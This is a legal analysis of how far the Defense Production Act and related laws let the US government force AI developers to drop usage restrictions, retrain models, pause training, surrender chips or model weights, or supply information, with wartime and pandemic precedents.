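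The scrap order shows that the Trump administration is willing to use the allocation power outside a war or pandemic, and that Commerce can do so quickly. It is a weaker precedent for changing usage terms, because it restricts who can buy the material but does not let those buyers ignore the seller's contract.

The same is true of the 2001 natural gas orders. During California's energy crisis, the government ordered companies to supply gas to a utility in the state. Baker says the government used section 101(c), the Act's separate energy power. The orders compelled suppliers to sell an existing product to a particular customer. But gas is the same product whoever buys it, and the orders did not test whether a supplier could limit how the customer used it.

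The developer could also argue that the military has less need to force broad terms on it when other suppliers have agreed to them. Waters (2026), in *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others*, reports that the Pentagon's agreements with companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection AI are meant to let it put their AI tools to "lawful operational use". This argument would not defeat an order, since the Act allows orders that are merely "appropriate", but it might make a judge more skeptical of one.

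A demand to switch off the software filters that block certain requests falls between changing a contract and retraining a model. Switching them off would take little work and leave the model unchanged. But the filters are part of the service the developer runs, so the developer could argue more plausibly than it could over a contract change that the government wanted a different service. That defense would mostly disappear if the developer had already switched the filters off for another customer.

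### A model retrained without its safeguards

Retraining would require the developer to create something new. The Act treats "development" of a critical technology item as a service, so the government could classify retraining that way and find the developer capable of it. The developer would reply that it does not perform that service for anyone, which is a ground for refusal under DPAS unless Commerce directs otherwise.

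On Baker's reading of their websites, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seem to require companies to accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. However, FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reprints the section of DPAS that lets suppliers refuse such orders. The agencies' position makes sense if they assume that Commerce would override a refusal. But that position is inferred from public guidance, which is a weak basis for ordering a company to redesign its main product.

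Baker considers the statute unclear on whether companies must supply products they do not ordinarily make. He concludes that if Congress intends to impose that duty, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

Baker is advising Congress about an ambiguous law and does not say that the government lacks the power. Rozenshtein combines Baker's point with the major questions doctrine to make a legal argument against the government. The government can answer that the Act is openly a law about directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorized some compulsion. Rozenshtein accepts that, but thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

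Baker also had a practical reason for wanting a clear rule. Section 707 protects companies that comply with an order, but in his view it does not cover tort claims, such as a lawsuit by someone injured by a defective product. A developer that removed a model's safeguards on government orders might therefore be sued over harm the model later caused. Congress dealt with a similar problem for pandemic products in a separate law, but Baker found signs that some companies delayed entering the market until Congress clarified that the law covered respiratory masks.

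The 2020 ventilator orders are the closest the government has come to compelling a new product. President Trump invoked the Act "ostensibly to compel businesses to manufacture such equipment", in Baker's words. General Motors and Ford built ventilators with the help of medical companies. In 2021 Merck similarly made a vaccine that Johnson & Johnson had developed. Baker says the government seems to have settled the question of new products case by case.

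These examples support the government's claim that a company can make something outside its usual business, but they don't show that the government can force an unwilling company to do so. The carmakers also had partners with working designs, and making ventilators did not require them to change their cars. A retraining order would make the developer alter its own product in a way it considered unsafe or wrong. It would also raise a free-speech objection that making ventilators did not.

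The DPAS procedure is also hard to apply to retraining. A rated order must include a delivery date, and a supplier must reject a date it cannot meet. A factory can usually estimate when it will finish a machine, but a developer may not know how long it will take to remove a model's refusals without making the model less accurate or reliable. It has to train the model, test it and perhaps start again, so it could reasonably offer a much later date than the Pentagon wanted.

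The Pentagon could not easily avoid these problems by adding the requirement to a contract the developer had already accepted. An amendment that significantly changes the supplier's production schedule counts as a new order, which the supplier can accept or reject. DPAS makes an exception for "a minor variation in size or design" before production starts, but removing safeguards from a finished model would hardly qualify.

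If the developer already has a version with fewer safeguards for internal testing, the Pentagon could say that it was ordering an existing product. If the developer had never sold that version, it could refuse under the rule for items made only for its own use, though Commerce could again direct it to accept the order. The government's case would be somewhat stronger than for retraining, because the developer would not have to build anything.

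Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

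The government would have a stronger position against an AI developer than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly gives the President power to compel companies and the All Writs Act does not. But the demand would be similar. Apple objected to creating a tool that would defeat the security of its own phones, and a developer would object to removing its own model's safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks courts might balk at such a demand even when a statute gives the government some power to compel.

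The magistrate judge's decision in the Apple case does not bind other courts, and it interpreted a different law. But the Pentagon would be asking for more than the FBI did. The FBI wanted help getting into particular phones, whereas the Pentagon would want a new general-purpose model that it could use indefinitely. Baker thought the Apple litigation might be a model for testing the Act's limits, but also a warning against testing them in a crisis, when the government is more likely to overreach and a company's trade secrets may come out.

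## Whether a developer can be made to pause

The Pentagon wanted more from Anthropic than the company was willing to supply, whereas a President seeking a pause would want a developer to supply less. The priority power is a poor tool for that because a rated order changes which customer comes first. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the Commerce Department assured businesses that rated orders "would not require a reduction in the total volume of orders".

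To make a developer pause, the President would probably have to use section 101(a), which gives the President power to allocate materials, services and facilities. It is unclear whether a power to decide where things go includes a power to stop people using them for a particular purpose.

### Which allocation orders can forbid a use

Commerce can issue three types of allocation order, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* defines as set-asides, directives and allotments.

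| Type | What Commerce can require | Example for an AI developer | Can it forbid a use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet | Keep 20,000 chips free for the Pentagon | Only indirectly, by tying up the chips |
| Directive | Take certain actions, or refrain from them | Stop using a data center for a particular training run | Yes |
| Allotment | Stay within a maximum quantity for a specific use | Train new models on no more than 30,000 chips | It can limit the use |

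A directive comes closest to a pause order. Commerce's examples of directives include an order to "stop or reduce production of an item" and an order not to use selected materials, services or facilities. The developer could not refuse a directive on the grounds that let it reject a rated order. If it could not comply fully, it would have to tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as possible in the meantime.

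These examples show how Commerce interprets its power, but a department cannot use a regulation to expand the power a statute gives it. Businesses also did not challenge the interpretation when Commerce proposed it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security received one comment on its 2010 draft and none on its 2014 draft, perhaps because it had not used the allocation power in decades.

The regulations also tie allocation to shortages. Commerce can allocate something only if priority orders would not get the government enough of it, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to supplies for the rest of the economy. *Priorities and Allocations* (Tucker 2022), a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes two similar situations imagined by other agencies. In one, a bus company reserves 40 percent of its capacity for an emergency. In the other, foot-and-mouth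 disease cuts the milk supply by 80 percent, and the Agriculture Department sends what is left to priority users such as school meal programs.

Before Commerce allocates anything, it must write a plan that includes an assessment of the effect on civilians. Each order needs a start date and an end date, so Commerce could not impose an open-ended pause, though it could issue another order when the first one ended. Commerce must also distribute orders equitably among suppliers and avoid taking a disproportionate share of any company's civilian market. An order that stopped one developer's work while its competitors carried on would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

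As Tucker points out, the executive branch wrote these limits and could change them without Congress. It could do so quickly because section 709 of the Act lets an agency skip public comment on a temporary rule in urgent and compelling circumstances.

### The closing of the gold mines

The closest precedent for a compulsory pause is Order L-208. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, used it to close "nonessential" gold mines. The U.S. Supreme Court described the order in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except basic upkeep, though small mines were exempt. The Board did not occupy the mines or make their owners sell any equipment, and it revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

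The Board relied on a wartime law that let the President allocate scarce materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary or appropriate. Congress used almost the same words in section 101(a), but left out the wartime law's requirement that the President be satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage.

Several mine owners sued for compensation and won in the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the government. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the majority defined allocation narrowly, as distributing or assigning something. Under that definition, stopping the mines from buying new equipment was an allocation, because it left more for other mines. But stopping them from using equipment they already owned "allocated nothing", because the Board had not required them to sell it to anyone who needed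 it more.

Chief Judge Jones dissented in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*. He agreed that the President had no authority to close a mine directly, but he thought the Board could validly forbid the mines to use scarce materials, including those they had on hand, and that this would have closed them anyway. Judge Laramore, who also dissented, thought too that the President had no power to close a business directly.

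The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1958, holding that the government owed the owners nothing because the order was a lawful regulation of resources needed for the war and did not take their property. The ruling helps a President who wants a pause, since the Court accepted a ban on using equipment that the owners already had. But the Court was deciding whether the government owed compensation, so the case is weaker authority on what "allocate" means. The order was also exceptional. Justice Harlan, in dissent, called it the only order of the war that expressly required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe cost.

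The gold-mine case applies best to an order about hardware. Commerce would do better to forbid a developer to use certain chips for a training run than to order it to stop developing a model, because even Jones thought that the government could not order a business to close. The purposes of the two orders are less alike. The War Production Board closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for copper and other metals, but a pause that left a developer's chips idle would not free anything for another use.

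### Korean War metals and pandemic masks

The Korean War controls are a better precedent in one respect, because the government imposed them under the Defense Production Act. Tucker describes caps and bans on civilian or nonessential uses of materials such as aluminum and rubber. The government also sharply limited non-housing construction and blocked almost all new amusement parks. Tucker's account combines the Second World War and the Korean War, so it does not establish which limits the government imposed under the Act.

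Congress knew in 1951 that the government might limit civilian production. An amendment that year, recorded in the U.S. Code, said that "limitations and restrictions on production of specific items" must not shut out new companies. This is good evidence that Congress understood the Act to allow some bans, and it weakens critics' argument that the Act is about production and not restriction. But Congress cut the power back in June 1953, during the Korean War, by generally ending government control of the civilian market except where a shortage would otherwise cause serious hardship.

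A 1946 Justice Department memorandum that Tucker quotes supports a broader view of allocation than the Court of Claims took. The department listed wartime rulings that let the government allocate scarce goods by restricting, diverting or conserving them. One allowed the government to prescribe the size of a standard loaf of bread, and another covered the use of materials that people already had on hand, whether they meant to use or sell them. The department was summarizing its own victories, though, and the government won them by arguing that it needed to manage scarce supplies.

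The most recent of the three precedents is the pandemic export order of April 2020, which FEMA issued under section 101 in *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020). The order barred exports of any of five types of protective equipment, including N95 masks and surgical gloves, without the agency's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it for export, return it for domestic use or buy it with a rated order.

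FEMA made an exception for American manufacturers with long-standing foreign customers if at least 80 percent of their domestic output had stayed in the country over the previous year. Anyone who violated the order faced up to a year in prison under the Act, or up to ten years under a general law against illegal exports. FEMA originally meant the order to end on August 10, 2020. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2020) notes that the agency extended it and changed the list of equipment, and Tucker gives the final end date as June 30, 2021.

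FEMA called its rule an allocation order, but the order is easy to overlook. Neenan and Nicastro wrote in 2023 that no President had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, citing a government report that covered 2017.

This precedent would appeal to a President who wanted to restrain AI because FEMA forbade a use without having to buy anything, and made companies ask for permission first. The result was a small licensing scheme under Title I, similar to the one that LawAI later outlined for AI chips. But FEMA justified its order by citing a shortage of masks in the United States, and a government that holds back a model because it is dangerous is not saving it for someone who needs it more.

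### Could a plentiful model meet section 101(b)?

Section 101(b) lets the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. The President must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for the material without disrupting its normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. When Commerce is in charge, the Secretary makes these findings in writing and sends them to the President for approval through two White House advisers.

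The findings can be brief. Trump's March 2020 finding, reproduced in the U.S. Code, was one sentence long and covered all the health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19. A court might be reluctant to question such a finding, especially in an emergency. But masks were obviously scarce in 2020, and a President would find it much harder to show a shortage of an AI model that was already available to everyone.

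A dangerous but plentiful model would fail the test. A developer can copy its weights at almost no cost, so the model itself is not scarce, even if the chips that run it are. The government would also have to show that it needed the model for national defense, even though its actual objection would be that too many people could use it.

The government would do better to argue that section 101(b) does not apply. An order to one company might not control "general distribution", and stopping a training run would not distribute anything, because the model would not exist yet. The government might also argue that paid access to a model is a service, and Congress mentioned only materials in section 101(b). But the executive branch has weakened that argument. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security inserted the words "[or service]" when it explained the required findings, and Trump's 2020 order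 referred to controlling materials "including applicable services".

Arguing that an order does not distribute anything raises a more basic problem. The President's power is to allocate, so an order with no effect on who gets what is probably outside section 101(a) as well. The government would therefore have to argue that the order distributes enough to count as an allocation, but is not a general distribution that requires the findings. That argument might work for an order moving one developer's chips to a defense project, but it would be much less convincing for a ban on releasing a model.

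The government might be able to make the findings honestly in one situation. Suppose a new model could find flaws in the software that runs the power grid, and the developer had only enough chips to serve a few thousand users at a time. The government could find that access to the model was scarce and essential to defending the grid, and reserve all of it for grid operators and the companies that write their software. The public would lose access because those users needed it more, but the government would have to release the model once it had met their needs, even if it still thought the model was dangerous.

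### Three kinds of pause

An order to halt a training run fits the Act best. The run depends on chips and buildings, which the Act covers, and Commerce can use a directive to forbid a particular use of them. If the government needed computing power for a defense program and could not get enough through priority orders, stopping the run would be a way to obtain it.

The order need not destroy the developer's work, because developers normally save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one. In 1942, the War Production Board similarly let mine owners maintain their machinery and keep their tunnels safe. But a developer with chips in other countries could move the training run there, since DPAS does not apply outside the United States.

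If the government had no use for the chips, its case would be much weaker. It could cite the Supreme Court's approval of the gold-mine order, but it would be asking a court to go further and accept a ban that freed no resources for other uses. It would also have to change Commerce's regulations, which require a supply problem before any allocation.

An order to withdraw a released model would be harder to justify under the Act. For a model that customers use over the internet, Commerce could direct the developer to stop using its chips to serve them. But Commerce's regulations bar it from using allocation to ration services at the retail level, which might protect ordinary subscribers. Customers may also have built their own products on the model, so withdrawing it could cause the kind of hardship that section 101(b) is supposed to prevent. If the developer had published the weights, an order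 to the developer could not recall copies that others had made.

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, not the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The Act is least suited to barring a class of research, such as work on models that improve themselves. A research field is not a material or a facility, and researchers who pursue their own ideas are not supplying a service that the government could redirect. The War Production Board faced a similar limit in 1942, when it could close gold mines but could not order the miners to work in copper mines.

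The government could restrict the resources that researchers use. During a chip shortage, Commerce might set an allotment for large training runs, much as earlier governments capped civilian use of aluminum. This would slow research that depended on very large runs, but it would also give researchers more reason to look for ways to train models with less computing power. Pausing a whole line of research would probably require an agreement among companies or a law passed by Congress.

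### Delaying a run by taking its chips

The government might also slow a developer down without ordering it to stop. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. On the first day, the government orders the developer to use 60,000 of those chips on a defense project for the next 90 days.

The other 40,000 chips complete 3.6 million chip-days of training during that time, leaving 5.4 million. Once the developer has all 100,000 chips again, it needs another 54 days to finish, so the run ends on day 144 instead of day 90.

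This calculation assumes that training is just as efficient on fewer chips. If the developer has to stop training until it gets all the chips back, the delay is 90 days. If it can rent replacements, the delay is shorter. A later order would also cause less delay. An order that began on day 60 would delay the run by only 45 days, because the developer could finish on the remaining chips before the order ended.

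If the government really needs the chips, an order like this is probably lawful. In a close parallel from October 1942, the War Production Board forbade the St. Regis Paper Company to acquire or process pulpwood without permission and told it to deliver its stock to other users. The company closed its mill, although the Board had not ordered it to. The Court of Claims held that the order was a valid allocation and that the closure was only a consequence of it.

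For the AI developer, the government might be able to use a rated order instead of an allocation order. The Pentagon could place a rated order for access to the computing power without a finding of scarcity, but it would have to show that it needed all 60,000 chips for the full 90 days.

The case is harder if officials mainly want the delay and use a defense project as an excuse. The gold-mine litigation is again the closest guide. The War Production Board said it closed the mines because materials were short, but the Court of Claims found that nobody involved in issuing the order believed this was its purpose, because earlier orders had already cut off the mines' supplies. Officials hoped that closing the gold mines would persuade the miners to move to copper mines. According to the court, no more than 100 of them moved to other mines and stayed for at least a year.

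The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that moving miners was "a dominating consideration", but not that it was the only one. It concluded that saving equipment and freeing workers were proper objectives, and found no suggestion that officials had acted for any reason other than concern for the war effort. On this reasoning, courts would probably uphold an order for chips that the Pentagon really needed, even if officials also welcomed the delay. National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so wanting to slow down a model that threatened it would not necessarily be improper.

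The Supreme Court's reasoning gives much less support to an order whose only real purpose is delay. In 1942, the War Production Board's stated and unstated aims both involved moving scarce resources to where the war effort needed them. If the Pentagon had no work for the 60,000 chips, it would be using an allocation order for a purpose that may not count as allocation. Officials could avoid the charge of pretext by admitting that they wanted a delay, but they would then have to persuade a court that the power to allocate chips includes the power to keep them idle.

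A developer would need evidence of the government's real purpose. Idle chips would be the best evidence, especially if the government had used a set-aside to reserve them for orders that never came. It would also look suspicious if the Pentagon took the chips from a company in the middle of an important training run when other companies had spare capacity. Judges might consider such evidence, since the district court that ruled for Anthropic looked beyond the Pentagon's stated reasons for blacklisting the company.

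Winning in court might not help the developer much. The Supreme Court noted in the gold-mine case that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction. Jones thought this was "not a very practical remedy" in wartime, because a company that asked for one would seem to be hindering the war effort. The developer would also have to act fast, because if a court took more than 90 days to decide, the order would already have ended and the developer would have lost its 54 days.

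## Whether a developer can be made to hand over a model

An order to hand over a model could give the government anything from a login to the whole company, whereas an order to pause would leave the model with its developer. Some commentary on the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic did not clearly distinguish between these outcomes. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* described a threat to "seize the new technology" and quoted a Washington Post report that officials could force Anthropic to "share its novel technology". The court record describes a narrower threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

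The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats who holds a model, who decides on its release, who controls access and who has the final say as separate questions. It places seizing a company at the "outer edge" of a continuum. An order under the Act could target any of four points on that continuum.

| Demand | What the government gets | What the developer keeps | Prospects under the Act |
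|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of a model that the developer runs | The weights, and the ability to change the model or cut off a user | Good, at least on the developer's usual terms |
| A licensed copy | Weights to run on the government's own computers | Its own copy and its other customers | Uncertain |
| Exclusive possession | The only copy | Nothing of the model | Very poor |
| Control of the company | Decisions about models, staff and business | At most, formal ownership | None |

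Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued for public ownership of both developers, but nothing in the Act lets the President take over a company against its will. The government might buy a stake if the company agreed. Whether the President can obtain the model weights is less clear, and much of the answer depends on a power that the Act no longer contains.

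### The requisition power that lapsed

Title II of the 1950 Act let the President requisition property, meaning take it and pay for it. Congress had given the government similar powers in the Second World War. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Second War Powers Act expanded the military's authority to acquire private property by condemnation and other means, and clarified how much the government owed for property it requisitioned.

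Title II ended on June 30, 1953, under section 11 of that year's amendments to the Act (Nicastro 2024, *Mission Critical*, testimony to a House subcommittee). The same amendments renewed Title I.

This history supports an argument against using Title I to seize a model. If Title I's power to allocate materials had already let the President take property, Congress would have had little need for Title II. In 1953 Congress kept Title I and let Title II lapse, so a President who used Title I to take a model would be reviving a power that Congress gave up.

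The argument has limits, because Congress sometimes grants overlapping powers and it let Title II lapse without forbidding anything. The lapse also can't mean that no property changes hands under Title I, which has always made companies part with property. When the Army places a rated order for tires, for example, the manufacturer has to deliver them even if it would rather sell them to someone else.

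A rated order normally obtains the products a company sells, such as tires, while a requisition could also take the equipment used to make them, such as the machine that molds the tires. A model's weights are more like the equipment if the developer sells only access to the model, and more like the product if it licenses the weights to customers.

### Is a forced sale a seizure?

The government would reply that it was ordering and paying for a copy under a contract, not seizing anything, and that the developer would keep its own weights and go on serving its customers. Section 101(a) lets the President require a company to accept a contract, so the company's unwillingness would not turn the sale into a requisition.

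Two of the wartime cases support the government's position here. The Court of Claims upheld the order to deliver pulpwood, and although it ruled for the gold mines, it implied that making them sell their equipment to someone who needed it more would have been an allocation.

Pulpwood and mining equipment were scarce, and an order to deliver them moved them from one user to another. Copying a model's weights leaves everyone else's supply unchanged, so "allocate" does not describe it well. The government would do better to rely on the priority power, although the developer could then object that it does not supply weights.

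To decide whether an order was a procurement contract or a requisition, a court would probably look at which rights the developer lost. Payment wouldn't settle the question, because the government also had to pay for property it requisitioned. If the Pentagon ordered a six-month license to run a model on secure military computers for one program, and had to keep the weights secret and delete them at the end, the order would look like an unusual procurement contract. An order for a permanent right to copy the weights, retrain the model and share it with other contractors would look much more like a requisition.

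The outcome would also depend on whether the developer had shared its weights before. If it had licensed them to a cloud company or another agency, it could hardly claim not to supply them, and the government would have a reasonable case for a similar license. If no one outside the company had ever held the weights, the government would have to persuade a court that the Act covers them and that a company can be made to sell what it has never sold. The government could easily lose on either point.

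A demand for exclusive possession is much harder to defend, because the developer would have to delete its own copies and cut off its customers, and neither is part of supplying the Pentagon. The government could call this allocating the whole supply to itself, but a file that can be copied does not run out, so the only reason to demand every copy would be to deprive the developer of the model. Without Title II, the President has no clear power to do that. Officials might still be able to use the information power to inspect the weights, but that would not give the government a right to run them.

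### What the steel seizure case decided

The leading case on seizure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers planned a national strike for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. In the terms used above, Truman was taking control of the companies.

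The Court ruled against him on June 2. It held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Congress could authorize taking private property for public use, but had not authorized this seizure.

In *Youngstown*, the Court struck down Truman's order, which did not rest on the Defense Production Act. It did not strike down any part of the Act, though people sometimes describe the case that way. The Court named Title II of the Act as one of two laws that did let the President take property under certain conditions, and the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. The government's lawyers called the Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Title II remained in force for another year, until Congress let it lapse.

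A President who tried to seize an AI developer today would have less support from Congress than Truman had, because Truman could at least have tried to use Title II, which has since lapsed. The Court also gave weight to Congress's 1947 rejection of a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. A developer could cite the lapse of Title II in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since Congress voted down the 1947 proposal but let Title II end as the war was ending.

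*Youngstown* helps a developer much less against an order for a licensed copy. If a court decided that section 101(a) covers such an order, Congress would have authorized it, and the case would no longer apply.

### Other laws that let the President take over a plant

The second law that the Court named in 1952, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (the military draft law), is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) cites it as part of the legal basis for DPAS, along with two wartime laws. One of these is the mobilization provision in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Commerce still cites as section 2538, although Congress has renumbered it 4882.

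Under all three laws, the President can order goods from a company, and the company must put that order first. If it refuses, the President can take possession of its plant. The table follows the current U.S. Code text of *Utilization of industry*, *Industrial mobilization* and *Procurement of ships and material during war*.

| | Selective Service Act, section 18 | Title 10, section 4882 | Title 50, section 82 |
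|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When the President finds that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | In war or when war is imminent | In war |
| What the President can order | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, or for atomic energy programs | Necessary products or materials | Ships and war material |
| What the President can take after a refusal | A "plant, mine, or other facility" | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces | A factory equipped to produce ships or war material for the Navy |
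| Payment | Fair and just compensation for the goods, and as rent for the plant | Fair and just compensation for the goods, and a fair and just rental for the plant | A reasonable price for the goods, which the President sets |

Section 18 is the most useful of the three against a developer because a President could use it without a war or a declared emergency. But an order that requires payments of more than $25 million must wait until the President has notified the armed services committees and Congress has then been in session for 60 days. The section also lets either chamber block the order during that time, although the Supreme Court held in 1983 that a single chamber cannot veto executive action. A license for a leading model would probably cost more than $25 million, so the President could not use section 18 to get one quickly.

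Commerce relies on these laws only for their power to put government orders first, so it can't back a DPAS order with a threat to occupy a data center. In Executive Order 12742 of January 1991, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under all three laws but not the "taking authority", so under that order only the President can decide to take a plant.

Bush signed the order during a ten-month lapse in the Defense Production Act, and it kept existing DPAS rules and orders in effect as far as other laws allowed. A President could do the same if Congress let the Act lapse again. But the three laws cover less than the Act does. They mention articles, products and materials but not services, and the leading American developers sell their best models as services.

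### Is a data center a "plant"?

In ordinary English, a data center is a "facility", so section 18 might well cover one. A developer would reply that because the word follows "plant" and "mine", it should mean somewhere that produces physical goods. Title 10 is less favorable to the government, because the plant has to be equipped to "manufacture" supplies or be readily convertible to do so, and few people would say that a company manufactures a model. Section 82 has the broadest definition of a building, because its "factory" includes one used for "any process", which would suit a data center well. But that law also has the narrowest purpose, since it applies only in wartime and to factories that can produce ships or war material for the Navy.

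The government would also have to show that it had ordered an article or material, as section 18 requires. Model weights are no easier to classify under section 18 than under the Defense Production Act, and section 18 has no list of definitions. The purchase must also be exclusively for the armed forces. The Pentagon could argue that its own copy met this requirement even though civilians used the same model, but not if it shared that copy with civilian agencies.

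Many developers rent their computing power. Section 18 applies to a person "operating" a facility and lets the President take a facility "of such person". A developer that rents servers in a cloud company's building arguably does not operate the building, and the cloud company has not refused any order. Taking the building would also disrupt every other customer with servers there.

A lawful seizure would let the President operate the company's plant to produce the goods it refused to supply. The government would have to pay rent, and the law would not give it ownership of everything inside. Officials who controlled the servers might be able to copy the weights, but they would need a legal right to keep and use them afterward. They would also need the company's engineers to stay. In 1952, Truman's Commerce Secretary avoided a similar problem by leaving the steel companies' presidents in charge.

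These laws also strengthen the case against reading a seizure power into Title I. Each expressly allowed the President to "take immediate possession" after a refusal. Section 101(a) has no such language, and the Act instead punishes disobedience with fines and prison sentences.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so the first question is whether a model's weights are property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) argues that weights can be protected only as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, and weights are produced by a mathematical process. Patents protect specific inventions, not the accumulated data, computing and know-how that make a model good.

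The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data to register a pesticide. The Court ruled that if the company submitted data while the law promised to keep it secret, the agency could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensation. The closest parallel would be the Pentagon obtaining a developer's weights under a promise of secrecy and passing them to a rival contractor.

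Musser describes two tests for whether a regulation takes property. Under the first, a regulation is automatically a taking if it destroys all the property's economic value. Otherwise, a court weighs how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether its action resembled a classic seizure. Courts have rarely applied these tests to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test applied.

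If the government took every copy of a model, it would almost certainly owe the developer compensation. It would probably also owe compensation if it published the weights, because a trade secret loses its protection once it is public. The case is harder to judge if the government keeps its copy secret and puts it to military use, since the developer could keep selling access. But the government would still be using the developer's property for its own benefit, and a court might well require it to pay a reasonable license fee.

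If the developer supplied the copy under a rated order, it would normally be owed the contract price. But a developer that has never sold its weights has no comparable unrated order to base that price on, so someone would have to estimate it.

Courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. The cost of making the copy is close to zero, so it doesn't measure that loss. The cost of training the model is also a poor measure, because the developer keeps the model and may already have earned the money back.

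Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer from the rated-order example, expects its model to earn $6 billion in profit before newer ones replace it, including $300 million from selling access to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon takes a copy, Northgate loses the $300 million, and the copy might leak. If a leak would wipe out the other $5.7 billion, a 5 percent chance of one costs Northgate $285 million on average, for a total loss of $585 million. The total is $357 million at a 1 percent chance and $1.44 billion at 20 percent.

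Most of that range comes from a guess about military security, and a court might refuse to award compensation for a leak that had not happened. The $6 billion is also a guess, because a competitor could release a better model next month. The price would also depend on the terms of the license, because a right to retrain the model or share it with contractors would cost Northgate more than a right to run it for six months.

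Congress could make the problem easier to manage by setting up a process in advance. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which pesticide companies first took disputes about the value of their data to arbitration. Musser thinks such a system makes courts less likely to strike down a law or question the price.

The government might try to avoid paying by citing an emergency, but the precedents don't fit a Pentagon that wants to run a model for months. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without compensation, but the standard example is destroying a house to stop a fire from spreading. The gold-mine owners also got nothing for their closed mines, but the War Production Board never took the mines for its own use.

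Compensation may also be an inadequate remedy if the President had no authority to issue the order. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies could sue for their losses later. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and that the damage from running someone else's business would be difficult or impossible to measure. A developer could make both arguments about its weights, and would want to do so before handing them over, because it could never be sure afterward that the government had deleted every copy.

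## How far the government can demand information

Section 705, the information power, is the only part of the Act that a President is known to have used to compel AI developers. It lets the government obtain answers, documents and entry to buildings, but not products, which makes it easier to defend than Title I. Officials who could not lawfully order a company to supply its model weights might therefore try to stretch Section 705 by demanding the weights as information.

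### What section 705 allows

The table follows the text in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

| Subsection | Rule | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Information, reports and records | The President may obtain information and require reports and record-keeping, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" | Commerce asks for training plans and chip counts |
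| (a) Inspection | The President may inspect a person's books, records, other writings, premises or property | Officials visit a data center |
| (a) Testimony | The President may take testimony under oath | An engineer answers questions about a safety test |
| (b) Documents | A company can keep its records where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the President on what they contain | Original training logs stay in the data center |
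| (c) Penalties | A willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | The fine is trivial, but an executive could go to prison |
| (d) Confidentiality | Officials may not disclose information that the company asks them to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense | Competitors should not see a developer's answers |
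| (e) Witnesses | Anyone who receives a subpoena may have a lawyer and record the testimony | The engineer brings a lawyer |

The power applies to "any person", so Commerce could question a cloud company about a developer's training run. The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, and Congress left that judgment to the President. But Congress also required regulations that impose two checks. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

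If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order the person to testify or produce documents. The court can punish further refusal as contempt, which would probably worry a large developer more than a $10,000 fine.

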